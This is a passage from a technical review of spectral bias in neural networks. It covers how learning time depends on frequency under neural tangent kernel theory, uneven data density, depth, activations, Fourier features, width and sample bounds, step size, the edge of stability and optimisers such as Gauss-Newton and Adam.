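The 2019 paper also compares its $k^d$ with the update bound of Rahaman and colleagues. The two are only superficially similar, because the bound limits the size of a response in one direction, while the eigenvalue is a squared response averaged over directions.

Doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by 4 on the circle, by 8 on an ordinary sphere and by 1,024 on the unit sphere in ten-dimensional space. But this power law holds only at frequencies much higher than the sphere's dimension $D$. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in 784-dimensional space (the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit), it would predict that degree 2 takes $2^{784}$ times as long to learn as degree 1. Directly computing the two eigenvalues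 of the one-hidden-layer kernel with biases gives a ratio of about 1,000. Degree 3 then takes about 1,600 times as long as degree 2. In high dimensions, even the lowest frequencies are learned at very different speeds, but the exponent $D+1$ doesn't predict the ratios between their learning times.

### One equation per frequency

The same counting works when the data fill a flat region instead of a sphere. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting*, use it to write the training of a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer as an equation for each frequency. With $D$ inputs, and up to a constant that sets the unit of time, their linear frequency principle model is

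$$\frac{\partial\tilde r(\mathbf k)}{\partial t}=-\left[\frac{\langle a^2+w^2\rangle}{k^{D+3}}+\frac{\langle a^2w^2\rangle}{k^{D+1}}\right]\widetilde{\rho r}(\mathbf k).$$

Here $a$ is a unit's output weight, $w$ is the length of its input weight vector, and the angle brackets denote an average over the random starting values. $\rho$ is the density of the training data, and $\widetilde{\rho r}$ is the Fourier transform of $\rho$ times the residual $r$.

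Each unit computes $a\max(0,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+wc)$, where $c$ sets the position of its kink. Changing $a$ or $w$ changes the unit's slope and changing $c$ moves its kink, so the squared responses fall as $1/k^4$ and $1/k^2$ respectively, as they do with one input. Each unit's spectrum lies on a single line, and averaging over all directions of $\mathbf w$ spreads the part at frequency $k$ over a sphere of radius $k$, whose area grows as $k^{D-1}$. Dividing by that area gives the two rates in the equation.

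The kernel itself doesn't mix frequencies because the model assumes that $c$ varies widely between units. This makes kinks equally likely everywhere among the data, so the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the full derivation. If the biases have standard deviation $\sigma_b$, the rates are proportional to $1/\sigma_b$ and their error is of order $1/\sigma_b^3$, so the relative error shrinks as $1/\sigma_b^2$. Luo, Ma and colleagues analyse and test a version of the model that leaves out a term for the movement of the input weights, which they found too complicated to study. The 2021 model leaves out only the part of that term that comes from rotating the weight vectors, which exists only when the input has two or more dimensions.

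The first term dominates at low frequencies and the second at high ones. They are equal at

$$k_c=\sqrt{\frac{\langle a^2+w^2\rangle}{\langle a^2w^2\rangle}} .$$

Suppose there is one input and every unit starts with $|a|=0.1$ and $w=1$. Then $k_c$ is about 10. From $k=1$ to $k=5$ the learning time grows about 500-fold, close to the 625-fold growth of a $k^4$ law. From $k=50$ to $k=100$ it grows only 4.1-fold, close to the 4-fold growth of a $k^2$ law. If $|a|$ and $w$ both start at 10, $k_c$ is 0.14 and the $k^2$ law holds at almost every frequency of interest.

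$k_c$ also depends on how the network parametrises its biases. With an ordinary bias $b$ in place of $wc$, the averages in the 2020 derivation become $\langle w^3\rangle$ and $\langle a^2w\rangle$, so $k_c$ is about $w/a$. Larger input weights then extend the range of the slower law, and larger output weights shorten it.

Tests of the model compared functions at the end of training. If the network's output starts at zero and eventually fits all the examples, the model predicts that the network will learn the function $h$ that fits them with the smallest value of $\int|\tilde h(\mathbf k)|^2/\gamma(k)\,d\mathbf k$, where $\gamma(k)$ is the rate in square brackets. With one input, a rate of $1/k^2$ makes this integral proportional to $\int|h'|^2dx$, and the solution joins the data points with straight lines. A rate of $1/k^4$ makes it proportional to $\int|h''|^2dx$, and the solution is a cubic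 spline, a standard smooth curve through the points.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network of 40,000 hidden units from two initializations, one favouring each rate. In both cases the network's output, the model's prediction and the expected spline nearly coincided. For a network with two inputs and 160,000 units, trained on the four points of the XOR problem, the model also predicted the output across the whole square. The first version of the model, in *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* (2019), approximated a network of 500 units well, and the match improved as the network got wider.

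These results are strong evidence that the predicted rates are right relative to one another. They don't test the predicted learning times, because multiplying all the rates by the same factor leaves the final function unchanged. No paper in this series compares measured learning times for individual frequencies with the formula.

### Uneven data

The equations for different frequencies are independent only if the data density $\rho$ is constant. Otherwise the Fourier transform of $\rho r$ at one frequency depends on the residual $r$ at other frequencies, and plain waves are no longer eigenfunctions.

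On the circle, the kink in the kernel shows what replaces them. With a density $p(\theta)$, an eigenfunction $f$ satisfies

$$\int h(\theta-\theta')\,p(\theta')\,f(\theta')\,d\theta'=\lambda f(\theta).$$

For the network with biases, the slope of $h$ drops by $1/\pi$ at zero angle. Differentiating the equation twice turns this drop into $-p(\theta)f(\theta)/\pi$, plus smoother terms that matter less at high frequency. For a density that is constant on each of several arcs, Basri and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that the smoother terms don't affect the form of the equation:

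$$f''(\theta)=-\frac{p(\theta)}{\pi\lambda}\,f(\theta).$$

Their proof takes six derivatives and assumes a density that repeats every half turn, though they note that preprocessing the data removes the need for this assumption.

On each arc the solution is a wave with local frequency $\kappa=\sqrt{p/(\pi\lambda)}$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the same on every arc, so the eigenfunction oscillates faster where the data are denser. If three arcs have densities in the ratio 1:2:4, their local frequencies are in the ratio 1:1.41:2. Rearranging gives $\lambda=p/(\pi\kappa^2)$, so the time to learn a wave of frequency $\kappa$ on an arc of density $p$ grows as $\kappa^2/p$. The network learns the same wave four times as fast on an arc with four times the density.

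A target such as $\cos\kappa\theta$ has the same frequency everywhere, so it overlaps with several eigenfunctions, roughly one for each density. The part in the sparsest arc takes longest to learn because its eigenvalue is the smallest. Basri and colleagues proved an upper bound of order $\kappa^2/p^*$, up to logarithmic factors, on the time the network takes to learn the whole wave, where $p^*$ is the lowest density on the circle. The eigenvalue formula predicts the learning time itself.

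They tested the formula by training a network with one hidden layer on waves of different frequencies, with data densities in the ratio 1:2:4 across three arcs. In each arc the learning time grew as $\kappa^2$. The median ratios of learning times between the arcs were 1:1.96:3.89, within 3% of the prediction.

For higher dimensions, the corresponding law, $\kappa^{D+1}/p^*$, is a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument. Where the density is nearly constant over many wavelengths, the kernel acts as it does on a sphere with uniform density, but multiplied by the local density, so the eigenvalue for frequency $\kappa$ is proportional to $p/\kappa^{D+1}$. It also follows that on an ordinary sphere the local frequency of an eigenfunction should grow as the cube root of the density, not the square root.

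The tests on the ordinary sphere were less exact. Basri and colleagues gave the two halves of the sphere densities in the ratios 1:2, 1:3 and 1:4. Learning times grew roughly as $\kappa^3$ in each half, but the network learned only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast in the denser half. Basri and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the sensitivity of these experiments to sampling. All three ratios fit a learning time proportional to $\text{density}^{-0.8}$ instead of $\text{density}^{-1}$, so the cause may be systematic.

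Uneven data can reverse the usual order of learning, in which low frequencies come first. A wave in a dense region takes as long to learn as a lower-frequency wave in a sparse region when the ratio of their frequencies equals the square root of the density ratio. If one arc has nine times the density of another, the network learns frequency 5 in the dense arc before frequency 2 in the sparse one. In one illustration by Basri and colleagues, the network took 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency part of the target in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense region. Early stopping is meant to halt training before the network fits high-frequency noise, but training long enough to fit the signal in sparse regions gives the network time to fit the noise in dense ones.

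The proofs for arcs of constant density do not cover most real data, which cluster irregularly. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extends the theory to such data and proves that frequency bias is present there too. It uses a quadrature rule, a set of weights that makes a sum over the data points approximate an integral over the whole domain.

### Depth

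Adding layers to a fully connected ReLU network does not change the exponent of the eigenvalue decay. Bietti and Bach prove this by studying the kernel at angles near 0 and 180 degrees. The kernel is a function of the cosine $u$ of the angle between two inputs. If its least smooth part near $u=1$ is a multiple of $(1-u)^\nu$, with $\nu$ not a whole number, the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-(D+2\nu)}$. The behaviour near $u=-1$ can change the constant, or cancel the leading term at even or odd frequencies. For these networks $\nu=1/2$ at every depth, which is a kink at zero angle because $1-u$ is about half the squared angle. The eigenvalues therefore fall as $k^{-(D+1)}$.

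In a wide network, a hidden ReLU layer turns the cosine $u$ between two inputs into a new cosine $\kappa_1(u)$. The share of units that are on for both inputs, scaled to equal 1 for identical inputs, is $\kappa_0(u)$. For small $t$,

$$\kappa_1(1-t)\approx1-t+\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}t^{3/2},\qquad\kappa_0(1-t)\approx1-\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}t^{1/2}.$$

To first order, $\kappa_1$ leaves small angles unchanged, so each layer receives nearly the same angle as the one before. The tangent kernel multiplies its value from the previous layer by $\kappa_0$ and adds the new cosine. The kink comes from $\kappa_0$, and every layer adds another of the same kind. A network with $L$ layers, counting the output layer, has a kernel of height $L$ at zero angle and a kink $L(L-1)/2$ times as strong as that of a network with one hidden layer. Bietti and Bach accordingly find that the constant in front of $k^{-(D+1)}$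 grows quadratically with depth. Depth also removes the gap at odd frequencies found in networks with one hidden layer and no biases.

Depth does change the low end of the spectrum. For $L=10$, the kink relative to the kernel's height is nine times as strong as for $L=2$. The kernel therefore has a narrower peak, which makes its spectrum flatter at low frequencies. In 2020, Basri and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for several depths. At high frequencies the curves for all depths were parallel, with fitted slopes of 1.94 on the circle and 2.80 on the ordinary sphere, but at low frequencies the deeper networks had flatter curves. Basri and colleagues concluded that a deep network learns frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, while a shallow one does not. A $k^2$ law fitted at high frequencies will therefore exaggerate the spectral bias of a deep network at low ones.

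Basri and colleagues had found the equal slopes only numerically. According to Bietti and Bach, Geifman and colleagues (2020) then proved a lower bound on the eigenvalues of deep networks, which gives an upper limit on learning times. Geifman and colleagues also showed that the simpler Laplace kernel, $e^{-c\|\mathbf x-\mathbf y\|}$, has eigenvalues that decay at the same rate on the sphere. Bietti and Bach's theorem gives the decay rate, which limits learning times from both above and below.

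The result depends on how ReLU behaves at small angles. With a step activation, which outputs only 0 or 1, the cosine passes through $\kappa_0$ at every layer. Each pass takes a square root of the small quantity $t$, so $\nu$ halves with every added layer. On the circle the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-2}$ with one hidden layer, $k^{-1.5}$ with two and $k^{-1.25}$ with three. Adding layers would therefore reduce spectral bias, but the gradient of a step is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can train only the output weights.

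As a practical check, Bietti and Bach classified handwritten digits using the ReLU tangent kernels of networks with two to five layers. Test accuracy was between 98.46% and 98.53%. They take the theorem as a sign that the fixed-kernel regime does not capture what makes depth useful in fully connected networks, and they leave open whether depth helps convolutional ones.

### Activations and the scale of the weights

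Smoother activations give faster decay. If the activation has infinitely many derivatives, the tangent kernel on the sphere has no kink, and Bietti and Bach show that its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $k$. For tanh, Luo and colleagues derive rates that fall exponentially. With one input and input weights of size $w$, the part that comes from training the biases is proportional to

$$\frac{k^2}{w^3\sinh^2(\pi k/2w)} .$$

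For a given $w$, this varies with $k$ as the square of the bias response tabulated earlier for tanh units, so the size of the weights matters as much as the activation. Frequency 5 takes about 12,500 times as long as frequency 1 with $w=1$, but only 1.05 times as long with $w=20$. Luo and colleagues conclude from their model that the frequency principle doesn't require small starting weights. That holds for frequencies well above $w$, but a tanh network with steep units has almost no spectral bias at frequencies below $w$.

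Random weights also slow the decay. If the input weights are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the few unusually steep units supply most of the response at high frequencies. Averaging the formula over the weights gives a decay of roughly $e^{-1.5(\pi k/s)^{2/3}}$, which is slower than any exponential in $k$ but faster than any power law.

Smoothness alone does not determine how strongly a network favors low frequencies. The sine activation has infinitely many derivatives, yet its bias toward low frequencies is negligible up to a frequency that the designer chooses by setting the spread of the weights. A unit $\sin(wx+b)$ contains only the frequency $w$, so in a wide network with one hidden layer and random phases $b$, the speed at which the output weights and biases learn frequency $k$ is proportional to the share of units whose weight is close to $k$ in absolute value. If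 the weights are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the speed falls as $e^{-k^2/2s^2}$. For $s=30$, the network learns frequency 15 at 88% of the speed of the lowest frequencies, and frequency 120 at 0.03%.

A strong spectral bias can be useful when the target is smooth. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* uses small networks to reconstruct correlation functions, which describe how quantities at different points of a physical system are related. Training enforced a symmetry condition, the function's known behaviour at one end of the interval and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions satisfy all three conditions, but networks with tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, came within a few percent of the correct one. ReLU networks produced rougher, less accurate functions.

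### Changing the inputs

Transforming the inputs can speed up the learning of high frequencies without changing the activation. On the circle, suppose the network receives $(\cos m\theta,\sin m\theta)$ instead of $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. A target of frequency $mk$ in $\theta$ has frequency $k$ in the new angle $m\theta$, so the network learns it as fast as it learned frequency $k$ from the original inputs. With $m=14$, frequency 14 takes as long to learn as frequency 1 did before, instead of 431 times as long. But the output now repeats 14 times per turn, so the network can't represent frequency 4.

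Using many values of $m$ at once avoids this problem. Tancik and colleagues popularised such inputs, called Fourier features, in 2020, with the frequencies drawn at random. If all the features have equal weight, the cosine between two transformed inputs is the average of $\cos m(\theta-\theta')$ over the chosen $m$. The kernel still depends only on the difference between the angles, so on evenly spread data the waves remain eigenfunctions. Near zero difference, the transformed angle is the original one times the root-mean-square of the $m$'s. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases, the kink therefore becomes steeper by that factor. The eigenvalues at very high frequencies grow by the same factor but still fall as $1/k^2$. Fourier features also flatten the spectrum over the range of the chosen frequencies.

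In *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025) survey such remedies for networks that solve differential equations. They group the remedies into frequency shifting, frequency scaling and hybrid approaches, alongside multi-scale neural operators and diffusion models. Frequency scaling, like the single factor $m$ above, stretches the input so that fast waves become slow ones.

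### Losses on derivatives

The loss can also favour high frequencies. Differentiating a wave of frequency $k$ multiplies its amplitude by $k$, so a squared loss on the first derivative of the residual weights the squared error at frequency $k$ by $k^2$. If the waves are eigenfunctions with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, a squared loss on the $m$-th derivative changes the learning speed from $\lambda_k$ to $k^{2m}\lambda_k$. A first-derivative loss therefore multiplies the gradient's effect by $k^2$, not by $k$ as Xu and colleagues describe, because the residual and the network's response each gain a factor of $k$.

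Two common methods for solving differential equations use such losses. For Poisson's equation, which involves second derivatives, a physics-informed network minimises the squared error in the equation, while the Deep Ritz method minimises an energy that contains only first derivatives. For eigenvalues that fall as $1/k^2$, the predicted times are as follows.

| Quantity that training minimises | Weight at frequency $k$ | Learning time |
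|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the function | 1 | grows as $k^2$ |
| Deep Ritz energy | $k^2$ | same at all frequencies |
| Squared error in Poisson's equation | $k^4$ | falls as $1/k^2$ |

Xu and colleagues report that both methods generally learn low frequencies first, although by this calculation a physics-informed network should learn high frequencies first. The activation may explain the difference. A ReLU network's second derivative is zero except at its kinks, so it can't be used with the squared error in Poisson's equation, and the task needs a smooth activation such as tanh. The eigenvalues of networks with smooth activations eventually fall faster than any power of $k$, so no fixed number of derivatives can offset the decay at high enough frequencies.

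More derivatives also make training less stable. With the $k^4$ weight, eigenvalues that fall as $1/k^2$ and 1,001 evenly spaced points, the error at frequency 500 changes over 100,000 times as fast as the error at frequency 1, and the step size has to be small enough to keep the faster one stable. Xu and colleagues describe the Deep Ritz method as more stable but slower at high frequencies, and note that nobody had yet rigorously compared the formulations across different types of problem.

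## Finite width, finite samples, step size and choice of optimiser

The predicted learning times assume an extremely wide network, plentiful and evenly spread data, small steps and plain gradient descent. In practice, people train networks with at most thousands of units per layer on limited data, using steps nearly as large as training allows and, usually, Adam.

### Width

The $k^2$ law rests on the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which Basri and colleagues restate with its conditions. The network needs at least a constant times

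$$\frac{n^7}{\lambda_{\min}^4\,\kappa^2\,\epsilon^2\,\delta}$$

hidden units. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, $\kappa$ the standard deviation of the starting weights, $\epsilon$ the tolerance and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. For the 1,001 points in the timing experiments, $n^7$ alone is about $10^{21}$. The smallest eigenvalue adds to this. For the network with biases it is about $1/(2n)$, or 0.0005, so $1/\lambda_{\min}^4$ contributes another factor of $1.6\times10^{13}$.

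The shallow networks on the circle had 4,000 units, and the deep ones had 256 per layer. The step size was also far outside the theorem's range. The shallow runs used 0.01, while the theorem allows steps of order $\lambda_{\min}/n^2$, about $5\times10^{-10}$ if the constant is 1. The measured exponents still came within 0.3 of the predicted ones.

The two facts are compatible because the width is a sufficient condition. The proof guarantees that the network follows the fixed-kernel prediction above that width, but the prediction may still hold below it. The requirement is so large partly because the proof has to cover every possible set of labels, including labels that lie along the slowest eigenvector. For the target $\cos5\theta$, the distance from the starting weights to the solution is $5\pi$, or about 16, while for the worst labels of the same overall size it is $n$, or about 1,000.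 Units switch on and off more as the weights move further, so a proof that allows for the worst distance needs a much wider network.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, works out such a requirement with all its constants for a tanh network with one hidden layer and fixed biases. The proof assistant Lean checked every step of the proof. For 16 data points in 8 dimensions and a 99% chance of success, the theorem needs $2.5\times10^{15}$ units for a typical random draw of the points and $5.4\times10^{15}$ for the worst of ten draws. About $2\times10^8$ units are enough to bring the starting kernel close to its infinite-width value, but keeping it there during training takes about ten million times as many. Zhu also found a sharper estimate for the starting kernel that would cut the $2\times10^8$ about 45-fold, but this wouldn't change the total, which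 is set by the training requirement.

Later theorems need far fewer units but guarantee less. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), early proofs that gradient descent reaches a global optimum needed a width of about $n^6/\lambda_{\min}^4$. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) then showed that more than $n^2$ parameters are enough, which is about a million for 1,001 points. For deep ReLU networks, earlier proofs needed a width of order $n^8$ in every hidden layer. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) needs only one layer of width $n$, and the other layers can have any constant width. For classification, the width required in Ji and Telgarsky's *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) grows only as a power of $\log n$. These results bound the total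 loss or the share of misclassified examples, but they don't give the time at which each frequency is learned, so they can't replace the theorem behind the $k^2$ law.

Guarantees based on the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the kernel matrix $K$ also predict far slower training than is observed. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The classical bound, which shrinks at a rate set by $\lambda_{\min}$, stayed almost flat while the real loss fell quickly. Their formula, $\mathrm{tr}[(I-\eta K)^{2t}K]$, uses every eigenvalue of $K$ and followed the measured curve closely. It predicts the shape of the curve but not its overall scale.

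The formula works because real labels have little weight along the slow eigenvectors. For two inputs a small angle $\theta$ apart, the slow eigenvector is $(1,-1)$ and its eigenvalue is proportional to $\theta$. If similar inputs have similar labels, the two labels differ by at most a multiple of $\theta$, so their squared weight along this eigenvector is at most proportional to $\theta^2$. Marreddy and Liu measured the same relation, with squared weight proportional to the square of the eigenvalue, over most of the spectrum in convolutional and fully connected networks. A proof that allows for labels entirely along the slowest eigenvector therefore covers a case that real data rarely approach.

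The finite-width error is easier to estimate directly. Each entry of the starting kernel depends on the share of units that are active for both of two inputs, and with 4,000 independent units this share has a standard deviation of at most 0.008. This random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with width $N$. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) gives the same scaling for kernels in general, along with a systematic shift proportional to $1/N$. In the paper's simplified model of training, finite width hardly changed the eigenvalues but put more of the target into slow eigenfunctions. A narrow network can therefore learn a target more slowly than one would predict from its eigenvalues alone.

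### Finite samples

Arora and colleagues' theorem describes the residual only at the training points. The aliasing examples showed that a network can fit every one of these points and still oscillate strongly between them. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) bounds the error over the whole input distribution.

They compare the real residual $r_t$ with the ideal one, $r_t^\infty$, which a network of infinite width would have if it trained on infinite data. Along each eigenfunction of the kernel, the ideal residual decays as $e^{-\sigma t}$, where $\sigma$ is the eigenvalue. Let $P_j$ keep only the part of a function along the $j$ leading eigenfunctions, and let $\sigma_j$ be the smallest of their eigenvalues. If the smallest layer width $m$ is at least of order $T^4/\epsilon^2$ and the number of samples $n$ at least of order $T^2/\epsilon^2$,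 up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability, at every time $t\le T$,

$$\|P_j(r_t-r_t^\infty)\|^2\le\left(\frac{1-e^{-\sigma_jt}}{\sigma_j}\right)^{2}\epsilon,\qquad \|r_t-r_t^\infty\|^2\le t^2\epsilon .$$

The norms are averages over all inputs. The first bound never exceeds $\epsilon/\sigma_j^2$, so it levels off along fast eigenfunctions, while the bound on the total error grows as $t^2$. For $\sigma_j=0.1$ and $t=100$, the two bounds are $100\,\epsilon$ and $10{,}000\,\epsilon$. Unlike the upper limits on speed, this theorem limits how far the real network can deviate from a known curve in either direction, so it gives a prediction with a tolerance.

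The result covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. The network's output has to start at zero, which Bowman and Montúfar arrange by subtracting one copy of the network from an identical copy. For a fixed time and tolerance, the width has to grow only in proportion to the number of samples. One of their earlier theorems required many more samples than parameters.

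The time limit $T$ is necessary because the real and ideal networks can agree for a long time and then differ. On the circle, for example, a network without biases never learns frequency 3 from infinite data, but from 1,001 points it very slowly fits an alias of that frequency.

The theorem stops applying long before that point. With $\epsilon=0.1$, 1,001 samples, 4,000 units and all constants set to 1, its conditions hold only for times up to about 2.5. In the same units, a ReLU network with biases needs a time of about 9 to shrink the error at frequency 1 by a factor of $e$. To guarantee that the network follows the ideal dynamics until it has learned the $j$-th eigenfunction, the theorem requires a width of order $\sigma_j^{-8}$ and a sample size of order $\sigma_j^{-6}$. If eigenvalues fell as $1/k^2$, these would grow as $k^{16}$ and $k^{12}$. The theorem excludes ReLU, and the eigenvalues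 of smoother activations eventually fall faster, so the required width and sample size grow even faster. The theorem therefore supports the order of learning away from the training points, but not the learning times at frequencies as high as those that Basri and colleagues measured.

According to Bowman and Montúfar, Cao and colleagues' guarantee for the leading eigenfunctions requires a width of at least $\lambda^{-14}$, where $\lambda$ is the cutoff eigenvalue. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the minimum width is $10^{14}$ units.

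### Step size

Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, so the error flips sign and grows. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size to $\eta<2/\lambda_{\max}$ for every frequency. This limit holds even if the target has no component along the corresponding eigenvector, because any small error there would grow until it dominated.

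Since reducing the error at frequency $k$ to 5% takes about $3/(\eta\lambda_k)$ steps, no stable step size can do it in fewer than about

$$1.5\,\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_k}\ \text{steps}.$$

For the ReLU network with biases on 1,001 points, the largest eigenvalue belongs to the constant function and is about 176. The largest stable step size is 0.0114, and Basri and colleagues used 0.01, which is 88% of that limit. With their step size, the constant part of the error changes sign at every step and shrinks by 24%. Learning frequency 14 takes at least about 1,000 steps, and learning frequency 101 takes at least about 50,000. Tuning the step size can't lower these minimums, because they depend on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the eigenvalue at each frequency.

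### The edge of stability

The limit on the step size assumes that $\lambda_{\max}$ is fixed, but the loss surface changes during training. Its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, typically rises during full-batch gradient descent until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability in 2021. For the squared loss, the sharpness is nearly proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. The step size therefore ends up setting this eigenvalue, which limits the step size when the kernel is fixed.

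An effect called self-stabilisation keeps training from diverging there. When the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, the parameters begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillation pushes them towards regions of lower sharpness and then dies down, and the cycle starts again.

In the fixed-kernel regime, halving the step size and taking twice as many steps hardly changes what the network learns along the slow eigenvectors. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this trade at the edge of stability. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 512 units to classify 10,000 photographs as cars or trucks. When the sharpness reached $2/\eta$, they split the run in two. One copy kept the step size of 0.01 and the other halved it, which took it away from the edge. They compared the copies at equal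 values of step size times number of steps.

The copy at the edge was faster to fit mislabelled images and images far from their class average, while the copy with the smaller step was faster to fit typical images and images near the class boundary. A group of images gains at the edge when its gradient points along the sharpest direction and stays large. When Kwag and colleagues moved the distant images by the same amount but in random directions, so that their gradients no longer lined up, most of their advantage disappeared.

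Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) found in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the step size also changed the kernel's eigenvectors. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with different step sizes until each run reached roughly the same loss. Larger steps left the leading eigenvectors better aligned with the target. Most of the gain came in the short phases when the sharpness was falling. The alignment score, which is at most 1, rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step in those phases, but changed by between −0.0014 and 0.0003 per step while the sharpness was rising. Better alignment moves more of the target onto fast eigenvectors, so the network can learn it sooner than the initial kernel predicts.

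Neither study measured learning times by frequency. They show that the times predicted from a fixed kernel can be wrong once training reaches the edge of stability, but not whether high frequencies are then learned earlier or later than predicted.

### Optimisers that use curvature

Some optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix before each step, a technique called preconditioning. If the parameters follow $d\theta/dt=-M^{-1}\nabla L$, the chain rule gives the residual at the training points the same linear equation as before, with the kernel $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ replaced by

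$$K_M=J\,M^{-1}J^{\mathsf T},$$

where each row of $J$ is the gradient of the output at one training point. The choice of $M$ can therefore change the learning speed of every eigenvector.

The Gauss-Newton method uses $M=J^{\mathsf T}J$, an approximation to the curvature of the loss. The Levenberg-Marquardt method adds a damping term $\mu I$ to keep the matrix invertible. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) derive the speed along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$:

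$$\text{gradient descent: }\lambda,\qquad \text{Levenberg-Marquardt: }\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda},\qquad \text{Gauss-Newton: }1 .$$

Gauss-Newton needs a cutoff to avoid dividing by eigenvalues close to zero, and it never learns eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below the cutoff. It learns the rest at the same speed, whatever their frequency, so there is no spectral bias among them.

Putting the eigenvalues of the ReLU network with biases on 1,001 points into these formulas gives the following learning times, each relative to the time for frequency 1 with the same optimiser.

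| Frequency | Gradient descent | Levenberg-Marquardt, $\mu=0.5$ | Levenberg-Marquardt, $\mu=0.1$ | Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 14 | 431 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 101 | 23,000 | 101 | 21 | 1 |

With damping, the $k^2$ law still holds, but only at higher frequencies. Frequencies with eigenvalues well above $\mu$ are learned at nearly the same speed, while those with eigenvalues well below $\mu$ still take time proportional to $k^2$ to learn. The transition occurs at about frequency 10 for $\mu=0.5$ and 23 for $\mu=0.1$.

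Jiang, Voronin and colleagues tested the formulas on a small network with 80 hidden units, fitted to 100 points of a sum of three sine waves. Plain gradient descent learned the frequencies at different speeds. With Gauss-Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell exponentially at nearly the same speed. Levenberg-Marquardt was between the two, and closer to Gauss-Newton when $\mu$ was smaller. The advantage over gradient descent faded once the network left the fixed-kernel regime.

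The experimental results agree with the formulas but cover a narrow range of frequencies. The three waves complete 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cycles on the interval, so the $k^2$ law would predict only a 5.4-fold spread in learning times. None of them completes a whole number of cycles, so the discrete transform spreads each wave over many frequencies, and the ten error curves aren't ten independent tests. In a second experiment, a network learned to solve Poisson's equation on a square for solutions of three frequencies. With Levenberg-Marquardt, the loss fell at about the same speed for all three, and it did noticeably better than Adam at the higher frequencies.

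Methods that removed the bias generalised worse in the paper's other experiments. On a task where a small transformer learns to add numbers modulo a fixed number, a Gauss-Newton variant raised validation accuracy sooner than Adam but stalled at 45%, while Adam reached 100%. On handwritten digits, Levenberg-Marquardt also ended with lower test accuracy than first-order methods, but 2,000 steps of it followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW, a version of Adam, matched or beat the first-order result. The paper attributes the gap to curvature-based methods staying close to the fixed-kernel solution. Without spectral bias, a network also fits high-frequency noise as fast as the signal, which may contribute to the gap.

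Methods that only approximate the curvature don't necessarily remove the bias. Xu and colleagues report in their review that spectral bias also appears under L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. L-BFGS builds its estimate of the curvature from a few recent steps, so it can correct only a few directions at a time.

### Adam

Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, which amounts to preconditioning the gradient with a diagonal matrix. This equalises how fast parameters change, but it could equalise how fast frequencies are learned only if each parameter controlled a single frequency. In a ReLU network, each kink contributes to every frequency, so rescaling parameters one by one can't give each frequency its own correction.

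Adam can still weaken spectral bias over time, because its steps don't shrink with the gradient. When a very wide network with bias terms and $m$ hidden units learns a single wave $\cos k\theta$ on the circle, its weights must move a total distance of $\pi k$ for odd $k$, or about $\pi k/\sqrt m$ per unit. Adam moves every parameter by roughly $\eta$ per step, so learning takes about $\pi k/(\eta\sqrt m)$ steps, which grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $k^2$. This rough estimate fails when the target contains several waves, because the largest remaining errors then determine the gradient size that Adam divides by.

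Adam's rescaling also fades late in training. Adam divides each step by the typical size of the parameter's recent gradients plus a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, so once the gradients fall below that constant, the division no longer depends on their size. Ainslie and colleagues trained networks to solve a discretised Poisson equation, and in their two nonlinear architectures between 93.5% and 99.9% of the parameters had gradients below the constant by the end of training. For those parameters Adam had become plain gradient descent with a very large step. Directions with more high-frequency content were again learned more slowly, in the architectures that had such an order. Ainslie and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Khodakarami and colleagues, which found across several types of scientific problem that the strength of spectral bias depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture.

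### When a learning order by frequency exists

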